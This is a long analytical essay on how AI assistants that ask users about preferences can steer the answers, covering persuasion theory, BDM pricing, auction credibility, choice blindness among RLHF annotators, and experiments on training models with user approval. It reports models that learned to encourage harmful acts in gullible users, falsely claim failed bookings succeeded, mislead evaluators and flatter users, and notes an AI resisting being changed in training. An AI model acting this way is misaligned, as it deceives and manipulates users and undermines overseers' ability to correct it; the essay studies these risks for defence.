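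If the assistant asks one person with a consistent ranking to compare whole flights, the order of the questions alone cannot mislead her, because her favourite wins every comparison it appears in. Questions about single features are riskier. Suppose her favourite is a cheap four-hour flight that leaves at 6 a.m. If the assistant first asks whether she would rather travel in the morning or the afternoon, she may honestly say "afternoon" and never see that flight.

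### Selected facts

An assistant can also influence an answer by choosing what the user learns before she answers. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this can work on a perfectly rational person who knows how the information is being chosen.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but by law he must report the full result.

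Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that a defendant in this group of 60 is as likely to be guilty as not, so she convicts all of them.

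The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as many as she would by acquitting everyone without hearing evidence.

There is a limit to what the prosecutor can achieve. Averaged over all possible results, the judge's belief must equal the 30 per cent she started with. Since she has to be at least 50 per cent sure to convict, the share of convictions cannot exceed

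0.30 / 0.50 = 60 per cent.

If she required 90 per cent certainty, the limit would be about 33 per cent. A user can therefore partly protect herself by demanding stronger evidence before agreeing to an expensive purchase.

The form of the question matters too. Suppose access to an airport lounge is worth £40 to a user if the lounge is quiet and £20 if it is crowded, and 30 per cent of lounges are quiet. The assistant earns a commission on each sale and chooses how to check for crowding. Its selective check resembles the prosecutor's investigation in that it reports all quiet lounges, and three in seven crowded ones, as quiet. The table assumes that the user knows this and cares only about the average value of what she buys.

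| What the assistant checks | Average value to her | Sales at a fixed price of £30 | Sales under BDM, prices from £0 to £50 equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £26 | 0% | 52% |
| Whether the lounge is quiet | £26 | 30% | 52% |
| The selective check | £26 | 60% | 52% |

At a fixed price, the assistant gains by bringing her valuation up to £30 as often as possible. Under this version of BDM, the chance of a sale rises in proportion to her bid, and no choice of true facts can raise her average bid. The assistant therefore gains nothing by selecting which facts to tell her, so BDM can restrain the questioner as well as the respondent.

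The protection depends on her knowing how the assistant chose its facts. If she took every report of a quiet lounge at face value, she would bid £40 in 60 per cent of cases and £20 in the rest. Her average bid would rise to £32 and the chance of a sale to 64 per cent. The protection also depends on every price in the range being equally likely, and the assistant may be the one that sets the prices.

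### The range of prices

In theory, the prices in a BDM draw should not affect anyone's bid. But Bohm, Linden and Sonnegard (1997), in *Eliciting Reservation Prices*, found that sellers asked for more when the highest price the draw could produce was unrealistically high. Two other ways of setting the maximum gave average prices that matched those in an incentive-compatible market.

The effect can be large even when the right answer is obvious. In *BDM Design Elements Pre-Analysis Plan*, Horlick, Palma and Drichoutis (2026) report an experiment in which people priced a card worth exactly $3. Participants asked for about $2.68 on average when the highest possible offer was $4, $3.41 when it was $6, and $5.45 when it was higher still. The researchers had expected the size of the shift to depend on people's attitudes to risk, but it did not. An earlier experiment by Drichoutis and colleagues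 found a smaller shift in the same direction.

A questioner can also move bids without changing the range of possible prices. Mazar, Koszegi and Ariely (2013), in *True Context-dependent Preferences*, offered 60 students a travel mug at a random price between $1 and $10. The price had a 50% chance of being $1 in the cheap market and a 50% chance of being $10 in the expensive one. Every student saw both markets and tossed a coin to decide which would apply, so they could not infer the mug's quality from the prices.

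| How students stated their bids | Cheap market | Expensive market |
|---|---|---|
| After the coin toss, for one market | $2.42 | $5.08 |
| Before the coin toss, for both markets | $3.09 | $3.44 |

Among students who bid in only one market, those in the expensive market offered about twice as much as those in the cheap one. The gap nearly vanished among the 20 students who bid in both. Misunderstanding the procedure could explain the first result but not the second, since a buyer who expects to pay her own bid should bid less when low prices are common, whether she bids in one market or both. Mazar and colleagues think prices distract people from what the product is worth to them, perhaps because people focus on getting a good deal.

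Their second experiment supports this explanation. Average bids for a $15 gift certificate were $5.24 in a cheap market and $8.48 in an expensive one. When other students first wrote down a figure and considered whether it was too high, too low or about right, their bids averaged $5.65 and $6.28 in the two markets. Most of them reconsidered only once, so an assistant could add this check with little extra effort, but an assistant that benefits from high bids has no reason to do so.

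Mamadehussene and Sguera (2023) offer a different explanation in *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism*. They argue that people need effort to work out what they want, and that the prices affect how much effort is worthwhile. For example, if almost every possible price is far above anything a buyer would pay, she has little reason to work out her exact limit. On this account BDM is still incentive compatible, because people honestly report what they have worked out. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a questioner who chooses the prices can still influence the answers.

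There is also evidence that careful design can keep mistakes rare. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues tested BDM in rural Uganda with a voucher of known value, and 86 per cent of participants bid optimally. Varying three features of the procedure made little difference. People who understand the rules and know what an item is worth may therefore be hard to steer. A user who is unsure what a direct flight is worth to her has less protection, and an assistant with a stake in her answer would also decide how thoroughly to explain the rules.

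### A seller who invents a bid

So far the questioner has followed its own rules. Akbarpour and Li study an auctioneer who breaks them when nobody can tell. If the bids in a sealed second-price auction are £10 and £6, the winner should pay the second bid, £6. But a seller who talks to each bidder privately can claim the second bid was £9 and charge that. The winner can't detect the lie, because someone might really have bid £9.

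Akbarpour and Li call a departure from the rules safe if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules. A procedure is credible if the auctioneer does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe departure. They cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

Their main result concerns auctions of a single item that earn the seller as much as possible on average. Only the winner pays, and the bidders' values are private, independent and drawn from the same distribution, which must meet a standard regularity condition. An auction is static if everyone bids once without learning anything about the other bids. Under these conditions, no auction is static, strategyproof and credible. Any two of these properties are possible together, and each pair picks out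 one familiar format:

| Format | Static | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price sealed auction | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price sealed auction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending auction | No | Yes | Yes |

(All three have a suitable minimum price, and the result for the ascending auction needs some further technical conditions.)

In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so the seller gains nothing by lying about the other bids. But bidders then have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. A sealed auction can make honest bidding the best strategy only if the winner's price depends on other people's bids, which the seller can misreport.

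The ascending auction avoids this problem because the seller never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose values are equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £10, which makes £5 the best minimum price, and the second-last bidder quits at £6. The seller can take £6 for certain or use a fake bid to push the price up. The remaining bidder has a three-quarters chance of staying until £7, so aiming for £7 earns £5.25 on average, and aiming for £9 earns £2.25. The seller does best to be honest, even if she speaks to each bidder separately by telephone.

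The same reasoning exposes a weakness in BDM. Suppose a user bids £6 for a mug and the random price is £2. An assistant trying to raise revenue can claim that the price was £5.90, which could equally have been drawn. If the user suspects this, she has a reason to bid less than £6, and the procedure is no longer truthful.

The version of BDM with a rising count would help, because the assistant can't charge the user a price just below her limit if it doesn't know the limit. It might still cheat by ignoring the random draw and stopping at whichever price it expects to be most profitable. Even then, the user does best to stay until the count reaches what the mug is worth to her, as long as her answer doesn't affect later prices.

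These results depend on what the seller wants. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that when the seller has private information about her costs, even the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible, although an ascending auction can still work. The user of an AI assistant may not know what the assistant gains from each answer, so she is more like a bidder who doesn't know the seller's costs than one who does.

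### What each remedy leaves open

The most obvious remedy is for the developer to fix and publish in advance the order of the questions, the range of prices and the sources that the assistant will check. The assistant then can't tailor them to each user, but the fixed order could still favour the airline with the highest commission. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor already follows such rules, since he chooses the investigation before he knows the result and reports everything it finds. Making the learning process unriggable would stop the assistant from steering it while it learns, but somebody would still have to choose the initial rules.

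Another safeguard is to use randomness that the questioner cannot control. The user could roll dice to set the BDM price, which would prevent the assistant from inventing one. But the range of possible prices could still influence the user's answer. Mazar and colleagues' students tossed the coin themselves, and their answers still followed the prices. Random ordering has a similar limit. It would give the user with cyclic preferences each of the three flights a third of the time, which favors no airline but doesn't show what she wants. Random wordings at least let a developer measure the effect of the wording.

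A log that the user can check would expose some kinds of cheating. Before the user bids, the assistant could commit to the BDM price using a digital equivalent of the sealed envelope in which Goethe put his minimum price, then reveal it afterwards. Without this, one user's log would prove little, because a price the assistant invented could also have come up by chance. An auditor could learn more by comparing many users. If prices from £0 to £10 are equally likely, about one in six people who buy after bidding £6 should pay between £5 and £6. If most of them do, the assistant is probably cheating.

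The log would also show that the assistant compared only two of the three possible pairs of flights, and asking about the third pair would reveal the cycle. The log would be less useful against selective presentation of facts. An auditor could see which sources the assistant consulted, but every entry might be true and complete, as the prosecutor's report was.

The developer could also have an administrator with no stake in the answers ask the questions. The administrator would have no reason to invent prices or choose a convenient order, so this remedy deals with more forms of steering than the others do. But the administrator still has to choose an order, a set of facts and a range of prices, and any of these choices may influence the answers by accident.

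It can also be hard to tell whether an AI system has a stake. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, consider an assistant whose developers judge it by how helpful its advice seems during the conversation. No company pays it a commission, but it may gain by being convincing or by recommending something unexpected. In one example they construct, such an assistant gives only accurate information, yet a rational user is no better off for consulting it. One remedy they mention is to measure satisfaction after users have acted on the advice. For a travel assistant, that would mean asking after the trip, although a user who never saw the other flights may not know what she missed.

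### What alignment researchers are asking for

Some AI safety researchers have begun to treat these as problems for economic theory. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to ask whether people who know that an AI is trying to deceive them can design rules that make it worthwhile for the AI to reveal more, for example by limiting the form of its messages. It also asks how much the model's conclusions change when people make mistakes or reason imperfectly.

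Limiting the form of the travel assistant's messages could mean requiring it to look up the same facts about every flight and present them in the same table. This would prevent it from choosing a different check for each airline, as long as whoever designed the table had no stake in the result. But it would also stop the assistant from investigating something that matters only to one user, such as whether an airport has step-free access.

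The agenda notes that AI systems differ from the senders in most economic models because developers can change an AI's objective through training in response to what it has done. Developers could penalise selective advice when they discover it, but AISI warns that an AI that knows it is in training may act to avoid being changed. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce how much information passes between them, so partly correcting an assistant's objective may not make its advice more informative.

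Immorlica and colleagues propose a related programme of designing both the rules for communication and the objective that guides the AI's replies. Their model leaves the final decision to the user, but they expect that AI systems may increasingly act without asking for approval. An assistant that can book a flight without approval has less need to steer the user's answer.

AISI also asks how well safety mechanisms would hold up if an AI could act in ways that nobody had anticipated. Proofs of credibility depend on a list of what the questioner can do. Akbarpour and Li, for example, assume that each bidder knows whether she won and what she paid. They note that this rules out an auctioneer who hires pickpockets to raise revenue. That assumption is reasonable for an auction house, but a complete list is harder to write for an AI system that can talk to a user at length and remember what persuaded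 her last time.

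## Whether AI systems in fact move the answers they collect

An assistant with a stake in a user's answer has many ways to cheat, but they matter only if its questions and advice change what people say. Some of the evidence comes from experiments where researchers change only the screen or the wording, and no system is trying to persuade anyone. In other experiments, researchers train a model on people's approval and study how it earns that approval.

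### Changing only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a simple driving game and then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. Each move lost a point, each coin earned a point, and reaching the goal earned 50. Everyone learned the same scoring rule, so the researchers knew what participants were supposed to want, which is rarely possible in research on preferences.

Even with a fixed scoring rule, people can compare routes in two sensible ways. They can count the points earned along each route, as most RLHF methods assume. Or they can judge the driving, by asking how far each route falls short of the best the driver could have done, a shortfall known as regret. Suppose the goal is ten squares away and each route covers three squares:

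| Route | Points earned so far | Best final score still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal, collecting a coin | −2 | 35 | 5 |
| Towards the goal | −3 | 40 | 0 |

People who count points prefer the route with the coin, while people who judge the driving prefer the route towards the goal. If someone picks the route towards the goal and the system assumes she was counting points, it will infer that she dislikes coins, because the two totals differ only by the coin.

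The researchers tried to move people towards one method or the other, and compared their answers with those of a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards counting points | Shift towards judging the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the points or the regret beside each route | 39 to 43 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to calculate one of the two | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | Significant (p < 0.01) |
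| Gave the same training, then asked about a different game | 10 | Significant (p < 0.01) | None |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

Displaying the figures worked even though nobody told participants to use them. In the experiment on wording, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

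A further experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers wrote a question to draw attention to both where each route ended and the points it earned. The question had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly moved people towards judging the driving. A questioner can therefore change answers without being able to predict how.

The effects of wording are less certain than the others. The statistical tests compared individual answers, and each group of nine people gave hundreds of them, so one or two unusual participants could have made a large difference.

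Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is convincing for the game, because every group had the same scoring rule. The same claim would be harder to make about a user's choice of flight, because a user with no settled preference may form one in response to the question.

They also suggest asking both kinds of question on purpose, because a system would understand more from both answers than from either alone. In a lottery, for example, counting points shows that winning is better than losing, and judging decisions shows that buying the ticket was unwise.

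### Defending a choice one did not make

An assistant may also influence people by misreporting what they said earlier. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between two faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. People notice more of the swaps, between a third and a half, when theswaps involve their moral and political opinions.

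Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people doing the work of RLHF annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty participants read pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

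One participant had chosen a reply that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The next page showed a reply stating that Lucifer is a planet. The participant defended this second reply as specific and accurate, and repeated its claim about how bright the object is in the night sky.

Some people noticed more than they reported. Forty per cent showed some awareness of the swaps, either during the task or in a questionnaire afterwards, and nine described the swaps there without having objected to any of them. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice rather than the reply on the screen. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a developer, who records only what annotators report. But it does affect what the experiment can show about preferences, because a person who assumes the website has made a mistake and carries on may have had a good reason for her original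 choice.

The 91 per cent figure is also not an error rate for RLHF data. Participants made their choices before the swap, and someone can prefer a reply for a sound reason and forget a minute later which text it was. But many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

The finding is more worrying for assistants that remember their users. If an assistant tells a user that she prefers cheap flights when she chose the short one, she may well accept the mistake and give reasons for that preference. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices of faces carried over into their later choices, and reversing their stated political opinions changed how they intended to vote. A false summary of one answer could therefore lead the user to match it in her next answer.

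### Replacing the annotators with AI judges

Developers sometimes use AI models as judges in place of human annotators, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models from eight companies. Each model compared two replies and gave its reasons. Wu then thanked the model for choosing the reply it had rejected and asked it to elaborate.

Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, accepting it at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. Several of the successful models seem to have relied on their own earlier reasons in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent, and three other models also did significantly worse. Six still corrected nearly every mistake.

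Pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly told a model which reply it had chosen but pushed it to change its mind, the typical model changed its choice 91 per cent of the time. All fifteen models predate the strongest ones now available, which may resist better. But a developer who replaces people with AI judges to avoid unstable answers should at least check how those judges respond to leading questions.

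### How unreliable answers escape notice

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring how often it gives the higher score to the reply people chose. To test whether this check would reveal bad data, Wu randomly reversed some of the choices in a public dataset of comparisons and trained reward models on the altered data.

Wu halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected replies by reversing 16.3 per cent of the choices for a model with 86 million parameters and 32.6 per cent for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy changed little at first, falling by less than one percentage point when Wu reversed a tenth of the choices.

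The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer reply A to reply B, which implies a score gap of ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39. If a share c of the recorded choices is reversed at random, A's recorded share becomes

0.80(1 − c) + 0.20c = 0.80 − 0.60c.

When c is 22 per cent, A's share is 67 per cent and the gap falls by half, to about 0.69. A still has the higher score, so a test that checks only which reply wins does not detect the error.

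A smaller gap makes the reward model less useful for choosing between replies. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 replies to the same prompt, then scored the picks with a model trained on the original data. The more choices Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random reply, and with half reversed they did not improve on it. But the reward model trained with half the choices reversed still scored its own picks higher as the number of replies grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working.

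The damage also depends on which answers are wrong. Reversing the 30 per cent of choices with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the widest gaps left most of it intact. This is a problem for developers because the AI judges were easiest to mislead on close calls, which are also where wording is most likely to sway a person.

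The experiment doesn't measure how many choices are wrong in real datasets. The inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest the number could be substantial, but an inconsistent rating is not the same as a reversed choice. Random reversals also shift the result less than steering does. In the example, reversing 22 per cent of choices at random leaves A with 67 per cent. If an assistant's wording moved 22 people in every 100 from A to B and nobody the other way, A would have 58 per cent, and moving 31 people would make B the winner.

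### Training on a thumbs-up

A model trained on people's answers can discover by trial and error what makes them approve, whereas a fixed interface can sway people only by accident or by design. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated this until ratings stopped improving.

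| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking a ticket when the booking system fails | No mention of the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | The user's good mood after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
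| Discussing politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking assistant sometimes ignored the failure and instead asked the user for more details, using a clarifying question to keep its rating up. In the conversations about risky decisions, the model gained by changing what the user did, because the user then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. This is an influence incentive in the full sense, although the researchers acknowledge that the set-up was unrealistic.

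Most real users would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore made only some of the simulated users susceptible, and described those users in the background notes as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the others properly. It also learned this when the notes did not call anyone gullible, as long as they distinguished the two groups in some other way.

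When only 2 per cent of users are susceptible, the harm is difficult to find. Someone who read 100 random conversations would expect to see two with susceptible users, and would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none. On standard tests for flattery and abusive language, the model trained with this share of susceptible users scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped more, but not reliably. The filter caught false statements more easily than leading questions. With it in place, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users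 from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

No real person took part, so the experiment shows what training can produce if some users give ratings of this kind, but not how many users do. Paid annotators give a model less opportunity for influence than users do, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply and can learn only what works on annotators in general. A personal assistant with memory has far more information about its user.

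### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and asked people to judge each model's work before and after RLHF. They did not design the training to produce misleading answers.

The evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a passage and ten minutes to check a program. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure how often the evaluators were wrong.

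| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators wrong before RLHF | Evaluators wrong after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from general chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Passages, reward from judgments on this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, people accepted 41 per cent of its answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards, when the reward came from judgments on the same task. The trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

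Paying evaluators for accuracy did not prevent this. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a passage and $1.50 for an incorrect one, but they could not check several thousand words in three minutes. They would probably have done better with more time, though annotators and users are often in a hurry too.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem by examining the model's internal activity. The method they used had identified deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly in earlier work, but it did no better than chance on the flaws that arose from ordinary RLHF.

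The experiment concerns facts, whereas a preference query has no answer key. If a model became better at getting users to say "cheap", approval would rise in the same way, but nobody could calculate how many of those users were wrong. Both 2024 studies also used models that are now far out of date. They showed that training on human approval can reward influence, but we need more recent evidence to know whether this happens in products.

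### The GPT-4o update

Training can turn a slight preference in people's answers into a consistent habit. Suppose annotators choose the reply that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time, other things being equal. The reward model will score agreement slightly higher, and a model that always gives the higher-scoring reply will agree every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data tilts the reward and the tilted reward shifts the trained model towards sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

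In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release.

The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably amplified the problem. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

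OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment and does not isolate the effect of the ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Still, OpenAI had access to the training records, and its account matches what we would expect from the experiments.

OpenAI's checks before the release failed to catch the problem. The company tried the model on a small number of users, whose ratings and choices suggested that they liked it. A few expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. It was using the same kind of answer to train the model and to judge the result, so a model that had become better at pleasing people would pass. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when user tests look good, and that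 it will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

GPT-4o may not have changed what anybody wanted. Many people enjoy praise, and the model may just have given them more of it. Users may have rated the replies sincerely, but their ratings could still be a poor guide to whether the replies were good for them.

### What a short conversation does to people's plans

Whether talking to an AI changes what people want or intend is a separate question, and the best recent evidence on it comes from economists. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly divided them into four groups:

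| | No conversation with an AI | Up to five minutes with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| No information about inflation | Control group | Conversation only |
| Told the actual rate of past inflation | Information only | Both |

This design separates the effect of people's beliefs about inflation from the effect of advice about what to do. Most people asked the AI about their household budgets, and it generally told them to cut back. The conversation changed how people's inflation expectations affected both their planned and actual spending.

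It left other things almost unchanged, including how uncertain people were about inflation, how they explained it and how well they understood economic concepts. Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what is going to happen without knowing what to do about it. For preference queries, the result means an assistant can change someone's stated plans without changing the beliefs behind them. A developer who checked only whether users had picked up false beliefs would miss this kind of influence.

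People also act on AI advice when their own savings are involved. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied customers of an American wealth-management website that introduced an AI assistant in November 2024. Investors began using it at different times, so Baldinger could compare portfolio changes between those who had started and those who had not. Using the assistant raised investment in index funds, relative to individual shares, by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the return investors lost through poor diversification by an average of 0.43 percentage points.

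These are real trades, but nobody assigned investors to the assistant at random. An investor who has just decided to tidy up her portfolio may open the assistant for that reason, and the comparison would then count her decision as an effect of the assistant.

Shopping studies are closer to the case of an assistant that earns a commission. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) found that AI recommendation systems consistently led people to spend more. They attribute the increase to subtle wording and the number of premium brands shown, not to differences in how good people thought the products were. An AI that asks about preferences can also vary its wording and how many premium options it shows. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* also found a significant shift in people's preferences when shopping assistants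 promoted particular books.

But an AI that sets out to change people's minds may fail. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had people discuss defence spending with a chatbot that argued for more of it, a chatbot that argued for less, or a neutral one. Among political moderates, the results were:

| Chatbot | People | Moved towards more spending | Moved towards less spending | Did not move |
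|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for less | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Neutral | 19 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| Argued for more | 20 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The chatbot that argued for less spending seems to have persuaded people. The one that argued for more changed people's answers but didn't persuade them on balance. Six of the 20 people who talked to it moved toward less spending, compared with two of the 19 who talked to the neutral chatbot. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions, but they suggest that a biased chatbot doesn't always move answers in the direction it argues for. An average can also hide these changes, because it can stay the same when equal numbers of people move in opposite directions.

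In these studies, people interacted with an AI whose behavior was fixed, and in some of them the researchers had told the AI what to promote. The studies show that an AI can influence people, sometimes within minutes, but not that an assistant would learn to do so for its own reasons.

### Questions about the system's own goals

No published study has found a deployed AI system slanting its questions about what it should do. An assistant would be doing this if it asked a user whether to check every airline or only the main ones, and had learned to call the longer search "slow" because users then choose the easier task. The trained models in the 2024 experiments influenced ratings of their replies, which is related but simpler. OpenAI's designers wrote the rating buttons for GPT-4o, and the model could change only the replies that people rated.

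The nearest example is still Armstrong and colleagues' grid-world agent, which went out of its way to ask the parent whose answer would give it the easier task. That agent could already predict both parents' answers, whereas a language model would have to learn which wordings sway which people. It would also be rewarded only later, when it did well on the easier task.

This delay may have protected users so far. Williams and colleagues mostly rewarded their models after one or two messages. When they tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models' behaviour did not get much worse. The researchers saw this as a weakness of their method and expected manipulation to become more effective as training over longer periods improved.

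The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that AI systems never slant their questions to influence the answers. An assistant that did this to a small group of users would probably pass the usual tests, and the users would be unlikely to notice. Outsiders cannot easily check either, because the developer holds the records of which questions the system asked, how it worded them and what it gained from the answers.

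A developer could look for this influence directly in tools that let a model write its own multiple-choice questions. A separate reviewer would mark which option in each question meant the least work for the model. The developer could then check whether successive versions of the model listed that option first more often or described it more favourably, and whether more users chose it. A rise in both might only mean that the easy option had become the better one. To test this, the developer could show some users the same options in random order, described in neutral words by someone else, and see whether they still chose the easy one as often.

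## Which influence on an answer is help and which is manipulation

An assistant that gives people useful information will sometimes change their minds. If a user doesn't know that the £90 flight has a tight connection, telling her may change her answer, and she would probably want to know. A standard for AI questioners therefore has to permit some influence and forbid the rest.

### Features that people can't judge without help

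Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that assistants rely too heavily on clarifying questions, which only work if users already know what they want. They borrow a classification of product features from economics:

| Type of feature | What the person needs before she can state a preference | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Only the question | Price |
| Experience | Examples to react to | A film that builds tension slowly |
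| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

The researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. People could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 per cent asked for both kinds. People stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after seeing examples and 75 per cent after an explanation. But the researchers counted any answer that wasn't blank as a preference, and nobody bought a sweater, so some of these preferences may be the non-attitudes that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

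Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter to her. An AI agent talks to her for up to five turns and recommends five items. She chooses one based on the features she knows about by then.

None of the five models tested led shoppers to the right item more than 56 per cent of the time in any category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94 per cent of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 28 per cent when it had to converse. No model volunteered explanations of technical features. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini's item descriptions with complete ones raised its success rate from 36 to 46 per cent. Stronger models released since then may explain more.

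This is good evidence that those assistants explained too little. The benchmark can measure help, but it can't detect manipulation, because the target item never changes. The shoppers are therefore discovering a preference, as Plott would expect, and an assistant has no way to alter what they want.

Help can also make people less careful. In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the assistant's recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They also accepted 52 per cent of flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39 per cent. The acceptance rate was 60 per cent when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about and 43 per cent when it concerned something else. An example of the second kind of mistake would be asking whether a user wanted to install a smart lock herself,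 then recommending one that fitted her answer but would arrive after her deadline.

The parts of the recommendation that the assistant had asked about also followed the user's choices, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting what she chose. In either case, a user's approval is weaker evidence that a plan is good if the assistant has just asked her about it.

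### Paying people to find out what they want

Even with a good explanation, a user has to make some effort to work out what an unfamiliar option is worth to her. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies people who find this effort burdensome and shows that BDM may give them too little reason to make it.

Suppose a new service is equally likely to be worth £0 or £10 to someone, and every BDM price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. If she bids £5 without finding out which it is worth, she gains £1.25 on average. If she finds out first, she gains £2.50 on average. She will therefore stay uninformed if she would pay more than £1.25 to avoid the time and trouble of finding out.

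The resulting bids can be worse than useless to a market researcher. To adapt an example from Camara and colleagues, suppose half of all people would value the service at £10 and the rest at £0. Everyone takes the same free quiz, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and sees only their own result. A good quiz correctly tells each person whether they would like the service, while a bad one tells everyone that they would. Nobody knows which kind it is, so people who get a positive result think they have a two-thirds chance of liking the service and bid £6.67.

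| Quiz | People with a positive result | Average bid | True average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Half | £3.33 | £5 |
| Bad | Everyone | £6.67 | £5 |

Every bid is honest, but a researcher who ignored the bids and guessed £5 would be closer.

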